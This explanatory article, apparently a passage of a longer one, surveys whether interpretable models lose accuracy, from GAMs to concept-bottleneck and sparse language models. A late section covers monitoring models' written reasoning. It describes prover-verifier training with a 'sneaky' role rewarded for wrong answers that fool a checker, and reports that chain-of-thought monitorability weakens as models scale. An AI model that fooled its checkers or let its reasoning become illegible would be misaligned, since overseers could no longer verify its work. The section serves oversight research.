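Most of these differences are smaller than the margins of error, which are about 0.02 to 0.03 for the AUC of most of the models. So the table doesn't show that the additive model is better than the neural network, but it gives no reason to prefer the network either. Simple models may do unusually well on this data because one of the features is an outside estimate of the applicant's risk, which already combines information from the applicant's records into a useful number.

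*GAMI-Net* (2020) introduces a GAM that fits each curve with a small neural network, and compares it with other models on many datasets. The table shows the prediction errors on five of these datasets as a percentage of the random forest's error, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Linear model | EBM | GAMI-Net | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no2 | 139 | 100 | 106 | 100 | 105 |
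| sensory | 110 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 112 |
| disclosure_z | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 117 |
| era | 107 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| treasury | 371 | 104 | 91 | 100 | 103 |

On the treasury data, a linear model has almost four times the error of a forest, while both kinds of GAM are close to the forest or better. A researcher who tested only the linear model would have concluded that interpretability greatly reduces accuracy here, but the linear model does poorly because it can only fit straight lines. These datasets have only about 1,000 records or fewer, though, which makes it hard for complex models to show an advantage. The margins on the errors are as large as 16 percent, so small differences between models mean little.

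The most thorough direct comparison is by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. They tested seven types of GAM against seven commonly used models on twenty datasets. They did 68,500 runs to try many settings, about 245 for each model on each dataset. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability on tables of data.

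This conclusion rules out only a strict trade-off, in which every gain in interpretability would lower accuracy. A few accurate GAMs are enough to refute that, even if a black box is clearly better on some of the twenty datasets. A developer with one dataset should therefore try a GAM before assuming that she needs a black box.

Whether a plain GAM can match a black box's accuracy depends largely on how much the features interact. *GAM(L)A* (2022) found no statistically significant difference in AUC between a GAM, a random forest and XGBoost on credit data, which it attributes to the data containing curved effects rather than interactions. On Boston house-price data, where interactions mattered, a plain GAM was less accurate than the black boxes.

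Interpretable models compare less favourably with black boxes when interpretability is defined more strictly. *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article in the business school INSEAD's magazine, INSEAD Knowledge, describes a study of nearly 100 datasets. The study's interpretable models were typically a few rules, a small tree or a linear model with few parameters, on the grounds that people can comprehend only about seven rules at once. Such a model could replace the black box without loss of accuracy on almost 70 percent of the datasets, but not on the rest.

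*The non-linear nature of the cost of comprehensibility* measures the loss in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. The loss is the difference between the scores of the best black box and the best readable model, divided by the higher score. If they score 0.80 and 0.76, the loss is 5 percent. The losses were small for most datasets but very large for a few, which is what "non-linear" in the title refers to.

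### Comparing interpretable models with each other

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* used 216 datasets to test sixteen interpretable methods, nine for predicting numbers and seven for choosing between two classes. Four methods are in both groups, so only twelve are distinct. The study included no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy any of these methods gives up compared with one.

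EBMs ranked first on the 137 datasets with a numeric outcome. The next group contained symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data; linear models that include products and powers of the features; and IGANN, a GAM that starts with straight lines and bends them only where necessary. Single trees and ordinary linear models were in the last group. When the researchers compared scores instead of ranks, the difference between EBMs and symbolic regression was not significant, so a short formula can be about as accurate as an EBM's curves.

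The 79 datasets with two classes showed no such ranking. EBMs had a slight advantage, and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly. The other methods' results overlapped so much that even a program trained on properties of the datasets, such as their size and how well single features separate the classes, could not predict which would do best. The only dependable way to choose a classifier is therefore to try several on the data at hand.

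GOSDT's small trees were slightly less accurate than traditional ones. The study calls the long computing time that such sparse models need an "interpretability tax". But the study limited each final training run to five minutes on a single processor core, so the extra time is small for a hospital that trains one model a year. It matters more to researchers who need many runs, such as the more than 700,000 in this study.

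The researchers also tested the models on shifted outcomes. For numeric outcomes, they removed a quarter of the range from the training data and tested the models on that quarter. This is like training a model of house prices without the most expensive quarter of houses, then using it to price them. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, but single trees fell in the ranking, probably because a tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in a leaf and so can't predict a higher price than any it was trained on. For data with two classes, the researchers changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two, and the ranking remained unclear.

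These tests cover only one kind of distribution shift. Each test still uses records from the same source as the training data, so it would not expose a model that treats asthma as a sign of low risk. The ranks also don't show how much accuracy each model lost.

### Tabular foundation models

The black boxes described so far each learn from a single table. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, is a large neural network already trained on a vast number of other tables, many of them artificial. A developer gives it her own records and a new case, and it predicts the outcome directly. It doesn't produce a curve for age or a list of rules for her records, so a person can't follow how it reaches its answer.

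These models have changed which black boxes do best. AIMultiple, an industry research firm, compared them with older methods in 2026. The table gives each group's best average AUC where the firm reports one.

| Datasets | Best foundation model | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 rows, numbers only | 0.937 | 0.912 (logistic regression) |
| 1,001 to 10,000 rows, numbers and categories | 0.855 | 0.834 (CatBoost, a type of boosted trees) |
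| Over 10,000 rows, numbers only | 0.996 | 0.970 (XGBoost) |

Foundation models took the top nine places on the smallest datasets. By the argument about estimation error, they should have done worse than simple models there, because a complex model needs more data. They probably did well because they had already learned from other tables and didn't have to learn everything from 1,000 rows.

The comparison apparently includes no EBM or other GAM, so it doesn't measure the gap between foundation models and the best readable ones. But if GAMs roughly match boosted trees, as in the older comparisons, and foundation models beat boosted trees by 0.02 to 0.03, the gap has probably widened by about that much on average. The conclusion that readable models match black boxes on tables dates from when boosted trees were the main competition. Researchers now need to compare readable models with foundation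 models.

Foundation models may also improve interpretable models, since they can show which pairs of features to include in a generalized additive model (GAM). But a GAM limited to single features and pairs can't represent an outcome that depends on five features in combination, however good the foundation model is.

### What a gap of 0.01 means

A difference of 0.01 in AUC, which researchers often treat as negligible, means that out of 100 random pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, the better model puts one more in the right order. Suppose that the risk scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of the same width, and that a hospital tolerates false alarms for 10 percent of healthy patients. A model with an AUC of 0.85 then finds 57.3 percent of the sick patients, and one with 0.86 finds 59.7 percent. In a hospital with 1,000 sick patients a year, the better model finds 24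 more.

Those 24 patients are a good reason to care about a difference of 0.01, but it is often hard to tell whether such a difference is real. About 480 of the 4,352 test patients in the pneumonia data died, so an AUC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about 0.02. Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise, because an unusually difficult set of patients lowers both scores. But on a small dataset, "no significant difference" may only mean that the test could not detect one. The difference may also disappear when the hospital uses the model. The X-ray networks tested by Zech and colleagues lost between 0.025 and 0.085 in AUC when they were used at another hospital.

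Averages over many datasets can also hide a large loss on one of them. An average loss of 0.01 over ten datasets could be a loss of 0.01 on each, or no loss on nine and 0.10 on the tenth. The study described by INSEAD Knowledge found something closer to the second pattern. A developer can't know beforehand which kind of dataset she has, so she should also train a good black box, at least to measure how much accuracy she loses with the readable model.

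The choice of datasets also affects the result. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* removed artificial datasets because many of them come from exact formulas that suit some models better than others. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares its new model with an EBM, RuleFit (which combines rules taken from trees) and boosted trees on 40 tasks, 16 of which are artificial and deliberately contain difficult interactions. Such tasks help show where a model fails, but they worsen a plain GAM's average result more than ordinary records would.

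A model can also lose a comparison because nobody adjusted its settings properly. The paper that introduced IGANN reported that it could outperform EBMs, especially on small datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that EBMs were often better, and suggested that the results differed because the earlier comparison had not allowed EBMs to use any pairs of features. Papers that introduce a new model are especially prone to this problem because their authors know their own method best and have an interest in its success.

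### How researchers score interpretability

Measuring a trade-off requires a score for interpretability as well as for accuracy. Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, built such a score to study predictions of daily bicycle traffic in four cities. They ranked types of model by how hard they are to interpret, following earlier literature, and ranked models within each type by their number of parameters.

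Among the readable models, the harder ones to interpret tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.38 after tuning (1 would mean that accuracy always rises with difficulty). Among the black boxes, the correlation was 0.20, or −0.05 with untuned models included. Obster and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy among readable models but not among black boxes. So a city that wants a readable model may have to choose between a very simple one and a more accurate one, but a more opaque black box doesn't necessarily predict better.

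The evidence for this is limited. All the data concern bicycles, and the researchers split the days of each year at random between training and testing, so the test doesn't show how well a model predicts a later year. They also cite the link between their scale and accuracy as support for the scale, so using the scale to show that interpretability and accuracy are linked would be circular.

Kruschel and colleagues instead judged interpretability by examining the models' visual output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* objects that their criteria produced counter-intuitive results, such as a low rank for decision trees. The objection is fair for small trees but less convincing for large ones, so a single rank for decision trees can't be right for both. Most people can read a tree with seven leaves in a minute. A tree with six levels, the most that *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*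 allowed, can have 64 leaves, and many readers would find a few curves easier to read.

The number of parts in a model depends on how a person inspects it. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* counts the separate parts a reviewer would have to inspect, but a curve with 200 steps is one part to somebody who looks at the plot and 200 to somebody who checks every value. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* therefore compares only models of the same family, such as two trees by their number of nodes. This is the safest method, but it can't settle whether a GAM is easier to understand than a tree, which researchers have to find out by testing people.

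### How an additive model can mislead its readers

The curves of a GAM show exactly how the model makes its predictions, but Zhang, Martinelli and John warn that people often read them as also showing how the world works. In one of their examples, which uses artificial data, the outcome depends directly on three features, X₁, X₅ and X₆, but X₅ is almost exactly the square of another feature, X₃. A GAM that uses X₃ instead of X₅ has an average error of 0.539, compared with 0.528 for the GAM with the right features. That difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. Someone who saw only the model with X₃ would get a clear and convincing plot for a feature that has no direct effect on the outcome.

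Developers can train the model with a penalty for curves that duplicate each other. This makes the model more stable, but the choice between two interchangeable features remains arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several good models instead of one.

Pair terms can mislead a reader even about the model itself. Another of their examples is

prediction = (the smaller of x₁ and x₂) − 0.1 × x₁ − 0.1 × x₂

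The curve for x₁ slopes downwards, but raising x₁ can still raise the prediction. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 3, the prediction is 0.6. Raising x₁ to 2 lowers the curve for x₁ by 0.1 but adds 1 through the pair term, so the prediction rises by 0.9 to 1.5. A doctor who looks only at the curve for one laboratory value could therefore be wrong about the direction of its effect on her patient's prediction, even though she can inspect every part of the model.

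## The trade-off in image models and language models

A GAM is readable only if its features are, and a single pixel value in an image means little on its own. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and a plot of how the 70,000th number affects the prediction would be exact but useless. Single words do have meanings, but what a word contributes depends on the words around it. In a film review, for example, the effect of "not" depends on whether "good" or "bad" follows it.

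A readable model of images or text has to turn the pixels or words into concepts a person recognises, and then reach its answer from those concepts. Large neural networks dominate vision and language, which Rudin attributes to the lack of noise in the labels, so a short decision tree is not a serious competitor. The useful comparison is between an ordinary network and one that its developer has partly constrained to a form people can follow.

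An early attempt, from the late 2010s, was the prototype network. It compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and adds up the similarities. A user can see, for example, that the network counted a bird's head as evidence for a sparrow because it resembled a sparrow's head in the training data. But the network measures similarity with its own internal numbers, so a person may not see why it treats two patches as alike.

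### From an image to named concepts to a label

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, give the intermediate concepts names. Suppose a hospital wants one to detect collapsed lungs:

1. Experts list the concepts that matter, such as a visible lung edge, a dark area without lung markings and a windpipe pushed to one side.
2. A neural network takes an X-ray and estimates which of these concepts are present.
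3. A final step, often a weighted sum, predicts the label from the concepts alone.

Training requires images labelled with concepts as well as answers. People can provide the concept labels, or an AI model that handles both images and text can provide them more cheaply.

The final step has no access to the image, so the concepts and their weights fully explain how the model gets from concepts to label. If the model marks a lung edge as visible and a doctor finds none, she can switch that concept off and get a new prediction. The concept list may also keep the model from using a shortcut such as chest drains, since the final step can't give weight to them directly unless someone lists them as a concept.

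However, the network that detects the concepts is still a black box, and it may rely on the drain when it estimates whether a lung edge is visible. Small differences in a concept's probability, such as 0.73 instead of 0.71, can also leak information unrelated to that concept to the final step. Developers can prevent this by rounding each probability to yes or no.

The accuracy cost arises when the concepts are incomplete. Suppose 100 X-rays have exactly the same concepts, and 80 of them show a collapsed lung. The final step has to give all 100 the same answer, so it is wrong for at least 20, even if a network with access to the images could tell them apart. Over all the images, the lowest possible error is

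lowest error = Σ (share of images with this combination of concepts) × (share of those images with the rarer label)

The missing information never reaches the final step, so neither more training images nor a larger network lowers this limit. Adding concepts to the list does lower it, but experts often can't name everything that matters, and a longer list gives users more to read.

### A side channel around the concepts

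Many developers restore the lost accuracy with a side channel, a set of extra numbers with no assigned meaning that the network computes from the image and passes straight to the final step. A concept model with a side channel can often match a black box's accuracy whatever concepts are on its list, but it may also stop using those concepts.

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes an extreme case in which the final step is a weighted sum that puts all its weight on one side-channel number, which already encodes the answer. A person can follow this step and still learn nothing about why the model gave that answer. Debot and Marra therefore distinguish functional interpretability, which means that a person can follow the final step, from representation interpretability, which means that everything the final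 step uses has a meaning.

To measure representation interpretability, they switch the side channel off by replacing its numbers with values that are the same for every image. Their score is

independence score = share of images for which the answer stays the same when the side channel is off

If a model scores 60 percent on 1,000 test images, the paper's inequality gives a margin of about 4 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The paper's own example gives 2 points, which is too narrow. The score also depends on how common each answer is. If a model predicts "no" for nine images in ten, and always predicts "no" with the side channel off, it scores 90 percent even though its concepts contribute nothing. Readers should therefore interpret the score together with the accuracy.

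Debot and Marra then trained models with a penalty for answers that change when the side channel is off. They varied the penalty to plot accuracy against independence for five designs. Two designs ended in a neural network, and the others in a weighted sum or logic rules. They used two image datasets. The first has 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the models had to predict whether annotators had labelled a person male, young or attractive, using other attributes such as blond hair as concepts. Each example in the second shows two handwritten digits, and the models had to give their sum, using the digits as concepts.

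| Images | Do the concepts contain enough information? | Final step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | No | All types | More independence costs some accuracy, and the developer can choose how much |
| Digit sums | Yes | Neural network | High accuracy without the side channel |
| Digit sums | Yes | Weighted sum or logic rules | Either very accurate but fully dependent on the side channel, or independent but very inaccurate |

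Without the penalty, all the models depended heavily on their side channels, even the networks that added digits, which could have been just as accurate without a side channel. Nothing in their training had rewarded using the concepts. So a model's reliance on a side channel doesn't prove that its concepts are inadequate.

The failure in the last row comes from the final step, a weighted sum. For each possible total, it adds a score for each digit and compares the result with a threshold. For a total of 7, the pairs (0, 7) and (1, 6) must score above the threshold, and (0, 6) and (1, 7) below it. The two correct pairs together must therefore score more than twice the threshold, and the two wrong pairs less. But both sets contain the same digits in the same positions, so their combined scores are equal. The model therefore needs the side channel even though the concepts contain all the information.

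A person would add the digits, and a linear model that outputs the total as a number could do the same. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from one particular readable form, not from readability in general. Debot and Marra removed the loss in another way, by supplying rules from decision trees to one of their designs that had failed to learn good logic rules itself. The design then became almost perfectly accurate and almost fully independent of its side channel.

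Reducing reliance on the side channel lowered accuracy very little on the face images in the one case for which the paper gives exact figures. The most accurate model with a weighted sum was right 84.94 percent of the time without the penalty and 84.75 percent with it. The penalty also shifted many of the largest weights for predicting youth from unnamed side-channel numbers to concepts such as grey hair. The penalized model still had a side channel, so the 0.19-point drop comes from using it less, not from removing it. The weights also describe how annotators labelled celebrities, which may not carry over to other people.

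### Language models with most connections removed

Concepts are harder to list for language than for faces, because a text can be about anything. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) let the network learn its own concepts and simplified the connections within it instead.

A transformer consists of many small units connected by weights. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero. Each unit is therefore connected to many others, and it often responds to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units. If only a few connections are allowed, spreading a concept this way leaves fewer connections for other uses.

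The OpenAI researchers enforced sparsity during training. They started with a dense network, and after every step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained.

The models learned to continue programs written in Python. To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on how it began. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still reach a loss of 0.15, which is roughly what a model gets by giving the right answer a probability of 86 percent. They froze all the other units at their average values, so that those units carried no information about the text.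 The remaining units form the circuit for the task, and the circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights that connect them. The overall score is the geometric mean of the 20 sizes, which keeps one huge circuit from dominating it.

A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted Python equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier in the text) finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The circuits were also necessary, since the model did much worse at a task when the researchers deleted the circuit for it and left the rest of the network intact.

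A small circuit can also show where a model will fail. In another task, the model must close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the signal over the whole text so far. Two opening brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Transferability requires this kind of knowledge, which the researchers got from the explanation before they had seen the model fail.

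The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and analysed them by hand, which took about a day each. The units in circuits for harder tasks often took part in other tasks. A circuit also explains a model's behaviour on only one kind of text, and the same weight may contribute to many circuits in different ways. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore examined weights one at a time. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

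### What larger models do to the trade-off

The sparse transformers show a trade-off directly, because the developer sets how many weights can be nonzero. With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting Python code.

Gao and colleagues plotted circuit size against prediction error for many models. The best models form a frontier, on which a developer can improve one measure only by worsening the other. Making the models larger improved the whole frontier, so a larger model could be both more capable and more interpretable than a smaller one.

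This happens even if the number of nonzero weights stays the same. A million nonzero weights average 100 per unit in a network of 10,000 units but only 10 per unit in a network of 100,000, so a person has fewer connections to trace for each unit. The larger network can also do more, because training can choose from many more places to put each nonzero weight.

Gao and colleagues report that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a very small size for a language model, remains a challenge. They also raise the possibility that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture, in which case even a perfectly traced circuit would be too large to understand.

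### Language models built around concepts

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable AI, has applied the concept bottleneck to language. Its team presented a concept-bottleneck language model for designing proteins at a conference in 2025. In February 2026 the company released a general language model with 8 billion parameters, which it calls the first inherently interpretable language model (*Steerling-8B*, 2026).

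The company first needed a list of concepts. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an automatic process extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. A second program then labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with them. The language model has a concept layer between its transformer and its output. For each word it might write next, the score is a sum:

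score of a word = contributions of named concepts + contributions of unnamed features + remainder

This sum is exact, so a user can see how much each named concept added to a word's score. She can also turn a concept up or down without retraining the model and see how the text changes.

The unnamed features and the remainder act as a side channel, carrying whatever the 33,000 concepts leave out. A user who wants to know why the model chose a word has to check how much of the score came from them. The concept layer accounts for only 4 percent of the parameters, and the transformer that detects the concepts is as hard to follow as any other. A user can therefore see which concepts led to a word, but not how the model detected those concepts.

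Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10 percent of those of open models of similar size, each trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. To measure the concept layer's effect on performance, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without it, over a more than thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made the models slightly worse, by the same amount at every scale. Larger models also identified the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder.

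These results agree with Gao and colleagues' finding that scale makes the trade-off milder. But they come from the company that developed the model and chose the measures of interpretability. Steerling-8B is also much smaller than the leading language models, and a performance loss that stayed constant over the tested range may change at their size.

### The cost of the constraint and the cost of less investment

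Some of the 10 percent gap between Steerling-8B and its competitors may come from the requirement that the model express its predictions partly through named concepts. The rest comes from the competitors' far greater computing power. For example, an ordinary model might score 70 on a benchmark, the same model trained with an eighth of the computing power might score 65, and an interpretable model trained with that smaller amount might score 63. The interpretable model would be 10 percent behind the best one, with 5 of the 7 points due to the difference in computing power and 2 due to the requirement to use named concepts.

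Only a comparison at equal computing power can separate these costs, so the company's scaling experiments are better evidence than its benchmark comparison. But the experiments don't settle how much of the remaining 2 points is inherent. A cost is inherent only if it would remain after engineers had put as much effort into the interpretable design as they have into ordinary transformers. Thousands of engineers have spent years improving those, while the concept layer is a recent addition.

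When a model relies on an incomplete list of concepts and has no side channel, some loss of accuracy is inherent, because engineering cannot recover information that the list leaves out. The digit models that ignored their concepts had a different problem, which a change in training solved without reducing accuracy.

Weight-sparse transformers have both kinds of drawback. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so if a dense model cost $1 million to train, a sparse one of similar ability would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Gao and colleagues think better engineering could reduce this considerably. Many units in their models stop responding to any input during training, which wastes computing power, and the software does not yet take full advantage of the weights that are zero.

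However, Gao and colleagues expect that networks with zeros in arbitrary places will never be as efficient as dense ones. The limit comes from hardware rather than readability itself, because AI chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and scattered zeros save little work. A sparse model given enough computing power might match a dense one, but a company that could afford it would get a far better dense model for the same money. Gao and colleagues conclude that their method can't produce an interpretable model at the frontier of capability. They have instead begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, as readable stand-ins for networks that people already use.

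### Written reasoning and the cost of keeping it legible

Language models can also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which makes the answers more accurate. This text consists of ordinary words, so it seems to offer an explanation without reducing accuracy, but training a model only to give correct answers does not reward it for keeping its reasoning easy to read.

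In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems with a reward for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct could do so reliably with solutions from before the training, but they were slower and less accurate with those from after it. The decline was greatest on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

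To restore legibility, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The large model practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
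3. The verifier trains again, with the new solutions added to its examples, and becomes harder to fool.

The sneaky role matters because a verifier trained only on honest mistakes may reward a solution for its style. Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people checked them faster and with fewer errors, although no people took part in the training. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often.

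But the helpful solutions were less accurate than those of the model trained only for correct answers. Restoring legibility gave up some, but not all, of the accuracy gained by training for correctness. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax. Accuracy was still improving in the later rounds, so some of the loss may have come from too little training.

The size of the verifier also matters. The method worked when the verifier had used about a thousandth of the large model's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, the training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. When the verifier was as large as the model, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check, perhaps because the training did little to reward solutions that a less capable reader could follow.

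One way to avoid losing accuracy for the sake of legibility is to let the model reason in whatever way works best and then write a separate solution for people to check. This may be enough for a mathematics problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish this kind of legibility, which lets a reader verify an answer, from an explanation of how the model reached it. If a hospital wants to know why a model recommended one patient for surgery over another, a persuasive justification written afterwards may have low fidelity to the process that produced the recommendation.

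People who supervise AI systems need access to a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as developers scale them towards greater intelligence. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar trend in its tests of unreleased models, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

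Developers can partly counteract this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards written reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It helped all three models they tested whose reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. But the reward is based on mutual information, so it doesn't guarantee that a person will find the reasoning easy to read.

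## Keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards

Concept layers, sparse weights and legible reasoning all require changes to the model, and most of these changes lower its performance. A developer can avoid that loss by leaving an accurate black box unchanged and adding a post-hoc explanation. The predictions stay the same, so the accuracy does too. But the explanation may have low fidelity, meaning that it doesn't match what the model does.

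### What 95 percent agreement means

Suppose a neural network predicts whether patients have an infection and is right 92 percent of the time. To explain it, a developer trains a small decision tree to reproduce its predictions. The tree is a surrogate for the whole network, and its fidelity is the share of patients for whom the two models make the same prediction, here 95 percent.

With only two possible answers, whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right:

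tree's accuracy = 92% − (disagreements where the network is right) + (disagreements where the network is wrong)

The tree's accuracy is 87 percent if the network is right whenever the two disagree, and 97 percent if the network is always wrong when they do. Either way, the tree misdescribes the network for one patient in twenty. A tree with 97 percent accuracy would be the better model, and the hospital should use it instead of the network.

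A surrogate's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its fidelity. A tree and the network could each be right about 92 percent of patients and still disagree on 16 percent, if they never err on the same patient.

A surrogate can also agree with the network on most patients and still explain little. If the network flags 5 percent of patients as infected, a surrogate that never flags anybody agrees with it 95 percent of the time and explains none of the flags. The disagreements may also be concentrated in one group. If a tree agrees with the network on 95 percent of patients, and all the disagreements concern patients over 80, who make up a tenth of the total, the tree misdescribes the network for half of that group.

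### Rudin's argument and a reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations added to a black box afterwards "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time. Users who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust any of the explanations, and so can't trust the black box either. If something looks odd, they have to troubleshoot both the explanation and the black box.

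A surrogate that matches every prediction of the black box may still compute those predictions differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, the secret model that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that does not use it. Rudin thinks this may well have happened, and suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

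*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a version of Rudin's first claim. It measures complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same outputs. If an explanation gave the model's answer for every input, a program for the explanation would also be a program for the model. An explanation that is much simpler than the model must therefore differ from it on at least one input. But they might differ on only one input in a billion, or only on an input unlike any real patient. A huge network that computes something simple can also have a short, perfect explanation.

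The main reply to Rudin is that an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. Suppose a lender says its model refuses every applicant who has missed three payments in the past year. If there are no exceptions, the rule is true and useful to those applicants, although it leaves out how the model treats everyone else. Researchers call a rule like this an anchor, and a perfect anchor if it has no exceptions. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove that a perfect anchor gives reliable information about a decision tree, however complicated the tree is.

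It is hard to know that an anchor is perfect. If the model makes exceptions for 1 percent of the applicants a rule covers, a check of 300 random ones will miss all the exceptions about 5 percent of the time. An imperfect explanation can still help someone who can check it. Günther and colleagues consider post-hoc explanations useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional false lead does little harm. An applicant who has only the lender's explanation can't check it, so Rudin's objection holds in that case. She would instead use a readable model from the start, which depends on finding one that is accurate enough.

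### The approximation dilemma

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe an "approximation dilemma" in which an explanation must be simple enough for its audience but still represent the model's essential features. They also report findings from psychology and the social sciences that good explanations are selective, so people may be satisfied with only the main causes of a decision.

Which details are essential depends on how the audience will use the explanation. A list of the five most important features in a pneumonia model could omit asthma and still have high average fidelity, because most patients don't have asthma. That list might be good enough for a manager who wants a general idea of the model, but dangerous for a doctor deciding whom to send home. A longer list might include asthma, but a busy doctor is less likely to read it. The developer therefore has to know what decision the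 explanation will inform before choosing what to leave out, and can't make that choice from a single fidelity score.

### Predicting from the explanation alone

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested how much of a black box an explanation conveys by trying to rebuild the black box's predictions from the explanation. They turned each explanation into one curve per feature, then added up the heights of the curves, as a reader of the plots might. They fitted nothing except the overall level, so that a learning procedure could not make up for a poor explanation.

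They compared four methods. LIME and SHAP score the features of one case at a time, so the researchers averaged the scores of cases with similar feature values to get curves. The other two methods produce curves directly:

- A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average prediction for each value of a feature. For age 70, it sets everybody's age to 70, leaves their other features alone and averages the model's predictions.
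- Accumulated local effects (ALE) divide the feature's range into short intervals, measure how much the prediction changes across each interval for the cases in it, and add up the changes.

The study used 13 real datasets with 270 to 8,192 records each, on subjects such as diabetes, wine quality and the strength of concrete. Selbæk and Hammer trained four black boxes on each dataset: a random forest, boosted trees, a neural network and a support vector machine. They scored the rebuilt predictions by AUC and R². AUC measures how well the rebuilt predictions match the real outcome, and applies only to the eight datasets with two classes. R², used on all 13 datasets, measures how well they reproduce the black box's output. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a constant guess at the average.

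| Predictor | AUC for the real outcome | R² against the black box |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of the four) | 0.917 | 1 by definition |
| GAM fitted directly to the data | 0.900 | – |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 0.798 |
| Rebuilt from PDP | 0.890 | 0.702 |
| Linear model fitted directly to the data | 0.883 | – |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 | 0.713 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 0.540 |

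Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's view. The black box is 0.017 more accurate than the GAM, and its SHAP curves show nearly as much about the outcome as the GAM does. A developer can therefore use the black box and lose little of the information the GAM would have given. Selbæk and Hammer add that a fidelity score can't show whether people can audit or contest a decision.

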